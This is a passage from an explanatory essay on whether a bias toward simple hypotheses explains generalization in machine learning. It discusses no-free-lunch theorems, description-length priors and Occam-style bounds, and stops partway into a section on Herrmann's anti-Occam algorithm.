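# Does simplicity cause machine learning models to generalize? The arguments against, and the replies

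## What it means to say that simplicity causes generalization

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, people should prefer the simpler of two theories. Philosophers and scientists have defended versions of it since Aristotle. Machine learning researchers adopted it as practical advice to choose a simple rule among those that fit a set of examples, on the grounds that it will predict new cases better. Since the 1990s, some computer scientists and philosophers have argued that this advice has no general justification. In their view, preferring rules with short descriptions helps only when the process that produced the data happens to favour rules that are short in the same sense. The dispute has returned with deep neural networks, whose success many researchers now explain by a built-in bias towards simple rules.

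The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance, which is how few and how concise a theory's basic principles are, from parsimony, which is how few kinds of thing it posits. The two can conflict. When astronomers posited Neptune, they added an object to the solar system but kept the laws of motion free of special exceptions. The machine learning debate is almost entirely about elegance, meaning roughly how short a rule is when written down.

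### Two kinds of error and the gap between them

In the most basic setting, a learning method receives labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling further ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of a buyer at a market who notes the colour and softness of each mango and whether it turned out to be good, and wants a rule for sorting the next batch. Each rule the method could choose is a hypothesis, and the set of these rules is its hypothesis class. If the class contains only straight lines across the colour-softness square, it can fit few patterns of good and bad mangoes. If it contains every polynomial curve, it can fit any pattern. Capacity is a property of the whole class, not of any single rule, and measures how many different labellings of a sample the class can fit.

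Two errors matter for a hypothesis h:

- training error = the share of the training examples that h labels wrongly
- error on new data = the probability that h wrongly labels a fresh example from the same source

The standard theory assumes that training examples and new examples all come independently from one fixed distribution. Since nobody knows that distribution, researchers estimate the error on new data by measuring the error on a test set of labelled examples held back from training. The generalization gap is the difference between the error on new data and the error on the training data.

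A rule can have a small gap and still be useless. If half of all mangoes are bad, the rule "every mango is good" will be wrong on about half of the training examples and about half of new ones, so its gap is close to zero. When people say that a model "generalizes well", they sometimes mean a small gap and sometimes a low error on new data. These are the same for hypotheses that fit the training data perfectly, because their gap equals their error on new data.

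Training data alone never single out one hypothesis. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies a model problem in which each input consists of seven yes-or-no values, which makes 128 possible inputs. Suppose a learner sees the correct labels of 64 of them. The other 64 can be labelled in 2^64 ways, about 20 billion billion, and all of these are compatible with zero training error. A learner that picked among them at random would do no better than chance on the unseen inputs. Any learner that does better must have an inductive bias, which is whatever makes training end at some hypotheses more often than at others that fit the training data equally well. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards hypotheses that are simple by some stated measure.

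### Measuring simplicity in bits

The usual measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a chosen code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares strings of 10,000 bits, which we can read as the labels of 10,000 inputs in a fixed order. One string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times. A one-line program with a loop prints it, and its labels follow the rule "every fourth input is positive". Another string comes from tosses of a fair coin. The shortest program that prints it almost certainly contains the whole string and an instruction to print it, so no rule for those labels is shorter than a list of them.

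Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, but that constant can be larger than the differences in complexity between small objects. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so researchers use substitutes. Mingard and colleagues apply a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, a standard way of shortening files, to the string of labels that a network produces. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses the size of a trained network's compressed file as an upper bound on the network's complexity.

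Most labellings cannot be compressed, whatever code one picks. There are only 2^m binary strings of length m, so fewer than 2^(m+1) objects can have a description of m bits or less. A code can therefore shorten fewer than one in 2^k of the 2^n labellings of n inputs by more than k bits. For example, it can save more than 20 bits on fewer than one labelling in a million. The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data, since afterwards one can always devise a code in which the observed string is simply "1". Simple target functions (a target function is the true relation between inputs and labels) are therefore extremely rare among all possible target functions. Much of the dispute depends on how common they are among the problems people actually bring to a learning method, which this argument does not settle.

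### How a code becomes a prior

Description lengths can also be converted into probabilities. For example, three hypotheses could have the codewords 0, 10 and 11, which are 1, 2 and 2 bits long. These codewords form a prefix code, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader of a long message can always tell where one ends and the next starts. If each hypothesis of length L gets the weight 2^-L, the weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which add up to one. By the Kraft inequality, the sum is at most one for every prefix code, so the weights can act as a prior, a distribution of belief over the hypotheses before any data come in. Conversely, for any prior P, there is a prefix code in which each hypothesis h takes −log₂ P(h) bits, rounded up to a whole number.

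A simplicity bias becomes ordinary Bayesian reasoning if the prior weights each hypothesis by two to the minus its length in bits. Suppose that two hypotheses, one 10 bits long and the other 20, both fit a set of noise-free labels perfectly. Both give the observed labels probability one, so the data favour neither, but the prior favours the shorter one by 2^10, or 1,024 to 1. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed weighting all computer programs in this way. The result is called the universal prior, and Wilson's account of deep learning uses a version of it.

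The correspondence shows that a preference for short hypotheses is a coherent prior, but it gives no reason to think that short hypotheses are more often right. A prior that favoured long, complicated rules would be just as coherent, and those rules would be short in the code that corresponds to it.

### Domingos's two razors

In a 1999 critique of Occam's razor, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos separated two claims that people had conflated. Sterkenburg (2024) quotes both in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. The first is that, if two hypotheses predict new data equally well, one should choose the simpler because simplicity is "desirable in itself". A short decision tree (a rule laid out as a branching series of questions) is easier to read and check than a long one, and hardly anyone objects to choosing it for that reason.

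The second razor is the claim that, of two hypotheses with equal training error, the simpler is likely to have the lower error on new data. Domingos argued that this is false as a general principle. Philosophers draw a similar distinction between adopting the simpler theory as a working tool and believing it because it is simpler. The second razor compares individual hypotheses, whereas the best-known theorems on learning concern whole hypothesis classes. Only the second razor is in dispute below.

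### Why deep networks revived the question

Statisticians long taught that a model flexible enough to fit anything will also fit the noise and predict badly. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the experiment that made this hard to maintain for neural networks. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues took a standard collection of labelled images and replaced the labels with random ones. Popular networks still reached nearly zero training error, but their error on new images was high because there was nothing to learn. With the true labels, networks of the same design also reached low training error, and they predicted new images well. Since these networks could evidently memorize random labels, a small hypothesis class cannot be the reason they did well on the real ones.

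Many hypotheses can fit the training data perfectly, so something must determine which one a model learns, and the popular candidate is a simplicity bias. Wilson illustrates the idea with a high-degree polynomial and a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. The polynomial can bend through almost any set of points, but when the points lie on a straight line, the penalty makes the straight line the preferred fit. The higher terms are used only when the data require them. Wilson holds that deep networks work in much the same way, combining a very flexible hypothesis class with a soft preference for simple hypotheses. The idea is still gaining adherents. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) presents Occam's razor as a promising solution to the puzzle, and argues that keeping a network's weights small, a standard practice in training, already acts as a strong prior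 for short programs.

### Three readings of the claim, and a test

"Simplicity causes generalization" can mean at least three things, and an argument that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

The unconditional reading is that a simplicity bias lowers error on new data, whatever the data are like. The philosopher Richard Swinburne holds a view of this kind about theories in general. He takes it as a basic principle, known without appeal to experience, that simplicity is evidence for truth. The no-free-lunch theorems bear directly on this reading because they show that all learners perform equally well when averaged over every possible target function.

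On the conditional reading, a simplicity bias helps when the data come from a suitable source and may do harm otherwise. Elliott Sober has long argued that appeals to parsimony in science rest on background assumptions particular to each subject. Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco (2022), in *Simple Models in Complex Worlds*, proved something similar for a formal problem in which a learner must pick the family of models that contains the true source. A penalty on complexity reduced the number of training examples the learner needed to do this reliably when the source was simple, and increased it when the source was complex. This reading is still causal, just as a fertilizer that works only on acid soil still causes the better harvest there.

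On the incidental reading, simplicity merely accompanies whatever causes generalization. For example, there are few short hypotheses, and a learner may generalize because it chose from a small number of hypotheses, whatever their length. Judea Pearl made this point in 1978, calling the simplicity of the hypotheses in such arguments "only incidental".

Two kinds of comparison can distinguish these readings. The first varies the strength of the simplicity bias while keeping the data fixed. If a learner with a weaker bias predicts just as well, simplicity was incidental. The second keeps the bias fixed and varies the target functions from simple to complex. If the unconditional reading is right, the simplicity-biased learner should keep its advantage over its rivals throughout. If the conditional reading is right, that advantage should shrink or become a disadvantage as the targets grow more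 complex. This comparison is informative only if "simple" means the same thing for the learner and the target.

The first comparison is hard to make because most ways of altering a network's bias also alter other things. Mingard and colleagues identify a related weakness in earlier work on simplicity bias. Researchers usually could not change the bias by much, so they could not rule out that some other property of the network produced the good predictions. Mingard and colleagues' own study varies both the bias and the complexity of the target.

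### The parties

Most of the original critics worked in machine learning in the 1990s. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer developed the no-free-lunch results, Geoffrey Webb ran experiments on decision trees that counted against the second razor, and Domingos combined the theoretical and experimental objections. More recently, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn argue that simplicity-based explanations of deep learning lack a step. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual hypothesis with good prediction, and they argue that the familiarity of the word "simplicity" makes the omission easy to miss. In *Solomonoff induction* (2026), Sterkenburg also disputes that the universal prior gives Occam's razor a foundation.

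On the other side, Wilson and the Oxford group of Mingard and Ard Louis argue that simplicity is a large part of why deep networks generalize. The Oxford group makes the condition explicit, crediting the networks' success to a simplicity bias combined with structure in the data. Grünwald, replying to Webb and Domingos, instead defends a preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, which can be clever even when the source of the data is very complex. In a 2024 paper, Sterkenburg takes a middle position and agrees with Domingos that no argument can favour simplicity in every domain. Sterkenburg still defends a preference for simple hypothesis classes, as long as what the user already knows about the problem constrains that preference.

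## The no-free-lunch argument

The most general argument against the second razor uses a theorem that applies to every possible learner, whether or not it prefers simple rules. In *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, Schaffer (1994) proved that a learner's good performance in some learning situations is offset by equally bad performance in others. Wolpert (1996) gave a fuller treatment in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, building on work from 1992. Researchers now call such results no-free-lunch theorems, a name Wolpert credits to David Haussler.

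In its simplest form, the theorem concerns a finite set of inputs, each with one of two labels. A learner is any fixed procedure that receives some labelled inputs and returns a hypothesis. Its off-training-set error is the share of inputs outside the training data that the hypothesis labels wrongly. Every learner's off-training-set error is exactly 1/2 when averaged uniformly over all target functions.

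### The proof by counting

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the central step for n inputs and k possible labels. A target function assigns one label to each input, so there are k^n target functions. Suppose a learner has seen the correct labels of m inputs. A function that fits these labels can take any value on each of the other n − m inputs, so k^(n−m) functions remain. For any one unseen input, k^(n−m−1) of these functions assign it each of the k labels, because the other n − m − 1 unseen inputs can still have any label. Whatever the learner predicts for that input, the prediction is right for exactly one in k of the functions that fit the data.

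The same count applies to every unseen input and every set of observed labels. The average off-training-set error is therefore 1 − 1/k for every learner, or 1/2 with two labels. The argument holds however the learner works, even if its hypothesis doesn't fit the training data. All k^(n−m) functions produce the same training data, so the learner has to respond to all of them in the same way.

Learners are equal in more than their average accuracy. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, describe somebody who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories. There are 128 possible learners, because a learner must fix a guess for each of seven possible records of the past. Each learner is right every day in one history, makes one mistake in three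 histories, makes two mistakes in another three, and is wrong every day in the remaining one. No learner is a safer choice than another, since they all do badly in the same number of histories.

The theorem extends to noisy labels, but it depends on how mistakes are scored. It holds when each prediction is either right or wrong. If the learner may instead predict any number and is scored by the squared distance from the true label of 0 or 1, always predicting 1/2 gives an error of 1/4, while predicting 0 or 1 gives an average error of 1/2. This advantage comes from hedging and has nothing to do with simplicity.

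### Eight inputs and two learners

Suppose each input consists of the answers to three yes-or-no questions about an object, so there are eight possible inputs. Five are in the training data, all labelled 0, and a learner must predict the labels of the other three. Learner A predicts 0 for all three, so its rule is "always 0", which is about as short as a rule can be. Learner B predicts 1 for all three, so its rule must specify which inputs get which label. Both rules fit the training data perfectly. The three unseen inputs can be labelled in 2^3 = 8 ways, and a learner's score is the share of these inputs it labels correctly.

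| Labels of the unseen inputs | A's score | B's score | Probability if the source favours 000 | Probability if the source favours 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 001, 010 or 100 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.05 each | 0.05 each |
| 011, 101 or 110 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.05 each | 0.05 each |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

If all eight completions are equally probable, A's average score is (1 + 2 + 1 + 0)/8 = 1/2, and so is B's. If the source of the data favours 000, A's expected score is 0.65 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 0) = 0.80, and B's is 0.20. If the source favours 111, A's expected score is 0.20 and B's is 0.80. Only the source differs between the three cases; learner A's procedure and the code that makes its rule short stay the same.

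Wolpert (2020) gives a general formula for this in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*. A learner's expected performance is the inner product of two lists of numbers, which is found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. One list depends only on the learner, like A's column of scores in the table. The other gives the probability of each target function given the training data, which depends only on the world. Performance is good when the large entries of the two lists fall in the same places, which Wolpert calls alignment. A simplicity bias affects only the learner's list, so whether it helps depends on the probabilities in the other list.

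AIhub's *A first principles theory of neural network generalization* (2021) describes an exact form of this trade-off for kernel regression, a method that predicts from the labels of similar training inputs and that very wide neural networks approximate. A target function can be broken down into a fixed set of basic patterns, each with a "learnability", a score for how fully the method recovers it. The learnabilities always add up to the number of training examples, so a kernel that learns smooth patterns from little data must need more data to learn others.

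### From the theorem to the second razor

The hypotheses of A and B both have zero training error, and A's is simpler, so the second razor favours A. If simplicity alone made lower error likely, A should score higher than B when nothing else is known about the source, but counting gives the two learners equal scores. Critics conclude that any reason to bet on A must be a reason to expect the source to favour 000, and the shortness of A's rule is not such a reason.

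The theorem also applies to cross-validation, which few people think of as biased. In cross-validation, a researcher trains several candidate methods on part of the data, measures their errors on the rest and keeps the method with the lowest error. Wolpert compared this with "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the method with the highest error. Both are fixed procedures for getting from training data to a hypothesis, so their average off-training-set errors are equal. Wolpert grants that hardly any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation, and takes this to show that scientists share an assumption about which target functions occur, although it is very hard to write down. Equal averages still allow one learner to beat another by a large margin on a few targets while never losing to it by as much on any other. Wolpert mentions that such differences might one day justify cross-validation,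 but this is speculation.

In *Reasoning and Logic*, a former defender of Occam's razor describes giving it up after reading Schaffer's papers, the no-free-lunch theorems and Webb's experiments on decision trees.

Webb (1996), in *The Law of Conservation of Generalization Performance*, drew the narrower conclusion from Schaffer's result that Occam's razor, if it is a useful bias, is useful only on some subset of possible learning tasks. The tasks that people actually set may be such a subset, because people choose features that they expect to be related to the labels, in a form that the learning system can express. Hardly anyone would mind if a system failed to predict labels from a random number generator, or if C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, failed to predict how many of an object's features are missing, since its trees cannot test for a missing value.

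Webb's argument gives a good reason to expect that real tasks are learnable, but much less reason to expect that they favour short rules. People who choose features with a particular system in mind make it likely that some hypothesis in the system's class fits well, but it could be one of the longer ones. Webb treated whether real tasks favour short rules as a question for experiment.

### What the uniform average assumes

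Most objections to the argument concern the uniform average. Giving every target function the same probability is equivalent to tossing a fair coin for the label of each input. The tosses are independent, so the labels already seen carry no information about the others. After a thousand inputs labelled 0, the probability that the next one is labelled 0 is still one half. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this observation to George Boole, who noted in 1854 that if each ball in a bag is equally likely to be black or white, past draws don't help predict future ones.

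Almost none of the targets in a uniform average are simple, also because a code fixed beforehand can shorten very few labellings. With 1,000 inputs, the chance that it can shorten a uniformly drawn target function by even a tenth is below 2^-99, or less than one in 10^29. The average therefore measures how a bias towards short rules performs almost entirely on targets with no short description, so it is no surprise that the bias gives no advantage.

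Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, accepted Schaffer's law but argued that it is relevant only in a uniformly random universe. The law adds up performance over all target functions without regard to how often each occurs. Rao and colleagues proposed weighting each target by its probability. They showed that this expected performance is the same for all learners only if the probabilities have certain symmetries, and that there is no reason to believe in advance that they do. The two lopsided sources in the table lack the required symmetry, which is why A and B perform differently there. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that the actual world is full of structure, but this claim needs its own evidence.

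Wolpert agrees that nobody has to believe in a uniform distribution and describes the average as a tool for comparing learners. But the fact that real problems are not uniformly distributed does not by itself support a simplicity bias. A source that gives 111 a probability of 0.65 is exactly as far from uniform as one that gives 000 the same probability. In 1996 Wolpert also averaged over all possible distributions of target functions and again found no difference between learners. He concluded that the uniform distribution is the average case, and that anyone who relies on a particular learner must show that the true distribution suits it.

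Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this last step because a uniform average over distributions only repeats the disputed assumption one level up. They also see no good reason to assign probabilities to possible worlds, and they argue that Wolpert must supply one. Without such probabilities, it can still be proved that every learner that works from data alone does badly on some source on which another learner does well. In a textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, a learner that sees at most half of the possible inputs has an expected error of at least 1/4 on some source on which another learner makes no errors.

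This weaker theorem allows some learners to be better than others. The philosopher Gordon Belot collected results about predicting endless sequences in which every learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same cases and in some others, so no learner is best.

The strength of the criticism of simplicity depends on which theorem critics use. They can claim without the uniform average that a simplicity bias sometimes fails where another learner would have succeeded, but they need that average to claim that a simplicity bias is no better on balance than the opposite bias.

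### Counting only the unseen inputs

Another objection is that off-training-set error is an unusual measure. Standard learning theory uses the error on a fresh draw from the source, which may repeat an input from the training data. On this measure, learners differ even under the uniform average. In the eight-input example, with every input equally likely, a learner that remembers the five observed labels will on average be right on 5 + 3 × 1/2 = 6.5 of the eight inputs, or about 81 percent, while one that ignores the data will average 50 percent. But this advantage comes from remembering labels, and A and B share it equally.

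The advantage also becomes negligible in problems of realistic size. Forty yes-or-no features give about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so a million training examples cover fewer than one in a million of them. If all inputs are equally probable, the two measures of error then differ by less than one in a million. In realistic sources, some inputs are far more common than others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite work by Roos and colleagues, who found that the two measures are often very close even then.

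Learning theorists have proved, without assumptions about which target functions are likely, that some methods come close to the best hypothesis in their class. Even though the two measures of error nearly coincide, such a method can still be no better on average than one that seeks out the worst hypothesis. This is because, under the uniform average, the best hypothesis is hardly better than the worst. When a coin toss decides the label of each of a trillion inputs, any hypothesis written down beforehand will be right on very nearly half of them. The best and worst hypotheses in a class of moderate size then both have an error close to 1/2, so the guarantee of coming close to the best still holds but is of no use.

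Wolpert also used the theorem to warn that low training error, a low-capacity hypothesis class and a large training set do not together imply that off-training-set error is probably low. Under the uniform average, a low-capacity class will almost never contain a hypothesis that fits a large sample well. If it does, the fit is luck, and each unseen label is still equally likely to take any value. A good fit is evidence of a good hypothesis only for someone who already thought the class might contain one.

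### Learners that take a hypothesis class as input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the theorem is often applied to methods it doesn't fit. It treats a learner as a function of the data alone, but many standard methods also need the user to supply a hypothesis class, a prior or a list of candidate methods, which expresses the user's assumptions about the problem. Without this input the method produces nothing. It therefore makes little sense to ask which features of the world would make such a method succeed "in itself". One can only ask whether it makes good use of the user's assumptions.

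Cross-validation passes this test. In a simplified version, the user trains M candidate methods on half of n examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the other half. For every source that produces independent examples, the expected error of the chosen method is at most that of the best candidate plus √(ln M / n). With ten candidates and 10,000 examples, the added term is about 1.5 percentage points. Under the same conditions, the error of anti-cross-validation approaches that of the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that cross-validation is justified relative to any given list of candidates and that anti-cross-validation is not. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorem, because on some sources every candidate is useless.

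David Hume argued that all reasoning from past to future presupposes that nature is uniform, and that nobody can justify this presupposition without circularity. Elliott Sober objected that even if every such inference needs some assumption, it does not follow that there is one assumption they all need. Sterkenburg and Grünwald extend this point to machine learning. They argue that users of a learning method rely on specific assumptions about the problem in front of them, and do not need a general belief that the world is suited to learning.

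This is a convincing defence of cross-validation, but it does little to support the second razor. A user who expects a simple target can supply a class of simple hypotheses, and a user who expects a complicated one can supply a different class of the same size. The method is equally justified in both cases. Sterkenburg later built on this argument to defend simple hypothesis classes, but that defence applies to whole classes and gives no reason to prefer an individual rule because it is short.

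Sterkenburg and Grünwald also concede that the user's assumptions need justification, which eventually leads back to Hume's problem. They add that deep networks fit their picture poorly, because it is contentious whether their learning method can be separated from its assumptions. A large network can represent almost any function, so choosing one assumes very little about the problem, and the training procedure favours some hypotheses over others. The critic can then ask again why this bias should suit the data at hand.

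### Learning the bias from past tasks

The theorem also applies to the argument that simple rules will work on the next problem because they worked on earlier ones. Wolpert shows this with an invented case. Professors Smith and Jones both design search algorithms, and Smith's have usually performed better. One learner predicts that Smith will keep winning, and another predicts that Jones will win from now on. Predicting the winner is itself a learning problem, in which each contest is an input and the winner is its label. The learner that predicts a reversal does better than the other in as many possible worlds as it does worse.

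Ebtekar and colleagues generalize this. They assume, in the learner's favor, that it sees the entire target function of every past task. There are N tasks, each with n inputs and k labels, so each task has k^n possible target functions. After M tasks, k^((N−M)n) sequences of target functions are still possible, and each of the k^n candidates for the next task occurs in exactly k^((N−M−1)n) of them. The proof applies the earlier counting argument, treating a whole task as a single input and its complete target function as a single label.

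Suppose, for example, that each task has eight possible inputs, each labeled yes or no, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible target functions. If the first twenty tasks all have very simple target functions, the remaining possible sequences still divide equally among all 256 functions for the twenty-first task. Averaged over these sequences, a learner that expects another simple target does no better than one that expects the pattern to break.

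Ebtekar and colleagues apply the result to evolution, which may seem to have acquired its biases from experience alone. In their toy model, the inputs and the labels are both the numbers from 0 to 18. Each creature is born with a fixed function from inputs to labels, and it survives a day if it gives the right label for that day's input. The right label is always the input itself. On the first three days the inputs are 4, 8 and 11, and 19^16 possible functions, about 288 quintillion, give the right label every time. One is the simple function f(x) = x. Another is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), with arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 18, which gives 9 for the input 0. If the infinite initial population contained all functions in equal proportions, only one in 19 of the survivors will get through the fourth day, which is no better than chance. Selection improves later predictions only if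 some functions were more common than others at the start.

So experience alone cannot produce an inductive bias. It is still useful to someone who already has a suitable one. For example, a person who already expects tasks to resemble one another can reasonably become more confident in simple rules after twenty successes. But this expectation does not come from the data, and Ebtekar and colleagues try to base it instead on a preference for programs that are accessible from what one already knows.

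### What the theorem rules out

The source that favours 111 refutes the unconditional reading, on which a simplicity bias helps whatever the data are like. With that source, A's preference for the short rule lowers its expected score to 0.20, below the 0.50 expected from random guessing. This counterexample does not rely on the uniform average, so objections to that average do not affect it. Someone who agrees with Richard Swinburne can still hold, as a basic principle, that simpler theories are more likely to be true. But when applied to prediction, this principle becomes a belief about which sources one will meet, and the theorem does not support that belief.

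The no-free-lunch argument does not refute the conditional reading. When the source favours 000, the same preference raises A's expected score from 0.50 to 0.80, and replacing A's bias with B's would lower it to 0.20, so simplicity is a cause of good prediction in that setting. Explaining the success of deep networks this way requires describing the source of the data as well as the network, because a preference for simple functions supplies only one of the two lists in Wolpert's inner product.

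## The argument that few hypotheses, not simple ones, secure the guarantee

Defenders of the second razor also cite a theorem. *Occam's razor* (Anselm Blumer and colleagues, 1987) proved that a learner will probably predict new examples well if it can always find a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits its training examples. Many people in machine learning have taken this as proof that simpler hypotheses generalize better. Critics accept the theorem but reject this reading. They point out that the proof depends only on how many hypotheses the learner chooses from, and that the guarantee covers short hypotheses because there are few of them.

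### A bound that counts hypotheses

Suppose a learner chooses from a finite hypothesis class H, fixed before anyone sees the data, and receives n training examples drawn independently from one source. Call a hypothesis bad if its error on new data is greater than e. A bad hypothesis labels any one example correctly with probability below 1 − e, so the probability that it fits all n examples is below (1 − e)^n. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. If |H| is the number of hypotheses in the class, it follows that:

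- probability that some bad hypothesis fits all n examples ≤ |H| × (1 − e)^n

For example, there are 1,024 strings of 10 bits, so a code can describe at most 1,024 rules with strings of that length. With 100 examples and e = 0.1, the bound is 1,024 × 0.9^100, or about 0.027. So before the data arrive, there is less than a 3 percent chance that any of these rules will fit all 100 examples and still have an error above 10 percent.

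Length affects the bound because each extra bit doubles the number of possible rules. This doubles the bound, and the learner needs about seven more examples to bring it back down. Longer rules therefore seem to need more evidence, which sounds like Occam's razor.

But the proof never uses the length of a rule. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and we make 1,024 new rules, each by tossing a coin to label every input. Almost certainly, none of these rules has a description much shorter than a million bits. If the learner chooses from them instead, |H| is still 1,024 and the bound is still 0.027.

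In the textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, Kearns and Vazirani (1994) first prove a version of the guarantee stated only in terms of the number of hypotheses, then derive the version about the length of hypotheses by counting strings. They nevertheless describe the result as a "formal justification" of Occam's principle in a restricted setting.

### Whether any rule fits

The two classes have the same guarantee, but they fit different data. Suppose the 100 training inputs are all different and the labels contain no noise. A coin-toss rule matches all 100 labels with probability 2^-100, so the chance that at least one of 1,024 such rules does is at most 2^-90, or less than one in 10^26. But if the target function is one of the short rules, that rule is certain to fit them.

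| Class fixed in advance | Bound on a bad rule fitting | Chance that some rule fits if the target is one of the short rules | Chance that some rule fits if the target is one of the coin-toss rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 rules of 10 bits | 0.027 | 1 | at most 2^-90 |
| 1,024 coin-toss rules | 0.027 | at most 2^-90 | 1 |

The last two columns show that the short rules do well when the source favours short rules, and that the coin-toss rules would do equally well if the target happened to be one of them. Hardly anyone expects that to happen, but this expectation rests on a belief about sources that the theorem doesn't assume.

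The theorem limits only the generalization gap. A standard extension covers hypotheses that do not fit the training data perfectly. With 10,000 examples, there is at least a 95 percent chance that all 1,024 rules in either class have a training error within 2.3 percentage points of their error on new data. If the target has nothing to do with the coin-toss rules, both errors will be close to 50 percent for every one of them, so the learner can estimate their error accurately even though they predict about as well as guessing.

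Sterkenburg stresses that guarantees of this kind describe what to expect before sampling, and strictly imply nothing about the particular hypothesis the learner then selects. The figure of 0.027 is therefore not the probability that a rule is bad given that it fits, though it is easily misread that way. If a coin-toss rule did fit 100 labels from an unrelated target, it would still be wrong on about half of the unseen inputs, and the bound holds only because such a fit is so improbable.

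### A small class of long rules

Coin-toss rules are an extreme case, but the same thing happens with rules that people might use. Kearns and Vazirani discuss rules that are lists of conditions, such as "soft, yellow and unbruised", which label an input positive if it meets every condition. With 100 yes-or-no features, a rule can require each feature, forbid it or ignore it, so there are 3^100 rules. A learner that chooses from all of them needs 1,072 examples to bring the chance that any rule with an error above 10 percent fits every example below 5 percent. A learner restricted to the roughly 1.3 million rules with at most three conditions needs only 163 examples for the same guarantee.

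The guarantee does not depend on brevity, because a small set of long rules also needs few examples. One such set contains every rule that includes 88 particular conditions, with any treatment of the other 12 features. There are 3^12, or 531,441, of these rules. Each has at least 88 conditions, and 154 examples are enough.

Kearns and Vazirani remark that it is often realistic to expect a target with few conditions, since people typically describe an object by a few of its many attributes. That is a sensible reason to start with the short rules, but it doesn't depend on the theorem. It rests on a testable claim about the targets people care about.

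A defender of simplicity could object that the long rules are short in a suitable code. A language could have a single symbol for the 88 shared conditions, and numbering the coin-toss rules from 0 to 1,023 would give each a 10-bit name. This is true, but it makes the rules in every small class simple, so "simple" would mean only that a rule was on a short list before the data came in.

### Giving each rule its own guarantee

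A refinement of the bound seems to make individual hypotheses relevant again. One can divide the permitted chance of failure, d, unequally among the hypotheses in the class. If a hypothesis with a codeword of L bits receives the share d × 2^-L, the shares add up to at most d, by the Kraft inequality. Then, with probability at least 1 − d, every hypothesis that fits all n examples has an error on new data of at most (L × ln 2 + ln(1/d))/n.

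With 1,000 examples and d = 0.05, this limit is about 1 percent for a fitting rule of 10 bits and about 14 percent for one of 200 bits. Here the shorter of two rules with equal training error has the better guarantee, which is close to what the second razor claims.

However, the user decides which rules get the short codewords. Swapping the codewords of these two rules before seeing the data would give a 1 percent limit to the rule that had the long codeword and a 14 percent limit to the other. Both sets of guarantees are valid, as long as the choice of code does not depend on the training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David derive a bound of this type in their textbook and at first present it as support for Occam's razor. They then correct themselves in a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, writing that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

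### From Pearl to Shalizi

Pearl had recognized most of this in 1978, nine years before Blumer and colleagues published their theorem. According to Sterkenburg, Pearl considered a language whose sentences express hypotheses, limited the complexity of the sentences, and showed that a tighter limit gives more assurance that a hypothesis that fits the data will predict well. Pearl added that any other part of the language with as many hypotheses would have given the same results. More precisely, the assurance depends on the number of different ways the hypotheses can label the sample. Pearl also wrote that "no logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility".

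Domingos used this point against the second razor in 1999. In his summary, the theorems apply when someone picks a small set of hypotheses before looking at the data and "by good fortune" one of them agrees closely with the data. The theorems don't help in choosing that set.

Cosma Shalizi's *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) makes the case with a deliberately complicated class of rules. It numbers all possible rules and lets the learner consider only those numbered m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. For m = 5 the rule's number already has 2,185 digits, so most of these rules are very long programs. But with 100 examples the class contains only 25 rules, because there are 25 primes up to 100. The chance that a rule in the class fits the examples and has an error above 10 percent is then at most 25 × 0.9^100, or about 0.0007, a better guarantee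 than the one for the 10-bit rules.

The rules in this example are simple by the standard of Kolmogorov complexity, even though they look baroque, because a short program can compute 5^(5^5), find the rule with that number and run it. Shalizi's argument still holds because, as Shalizi adds in the note, a random set of numbers would work as well as the primes. Rules picked at random from far down the list almost never have a short description.

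Shalizi also objects that Occam's razor concerns truth, while these theorems concern prediction. A model known to be false sometimes predicts better than the true one, if the true one is too complicated to estimate from the available data. This objection matters for the use of Occam's razor in science, but it doesn't apply to the second razor, which is a claim about error on new data.

### The anti-Occam algorithm

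Daniel Herrmann turned the criticism into a rival theorem in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020). PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner succeeds in this framework if it is highly likely to return a hypothesis with low error, whatever the distribution of the inputs. Blumer and colleagues also required that the computing time and the number of examples stay within reasonable limits.

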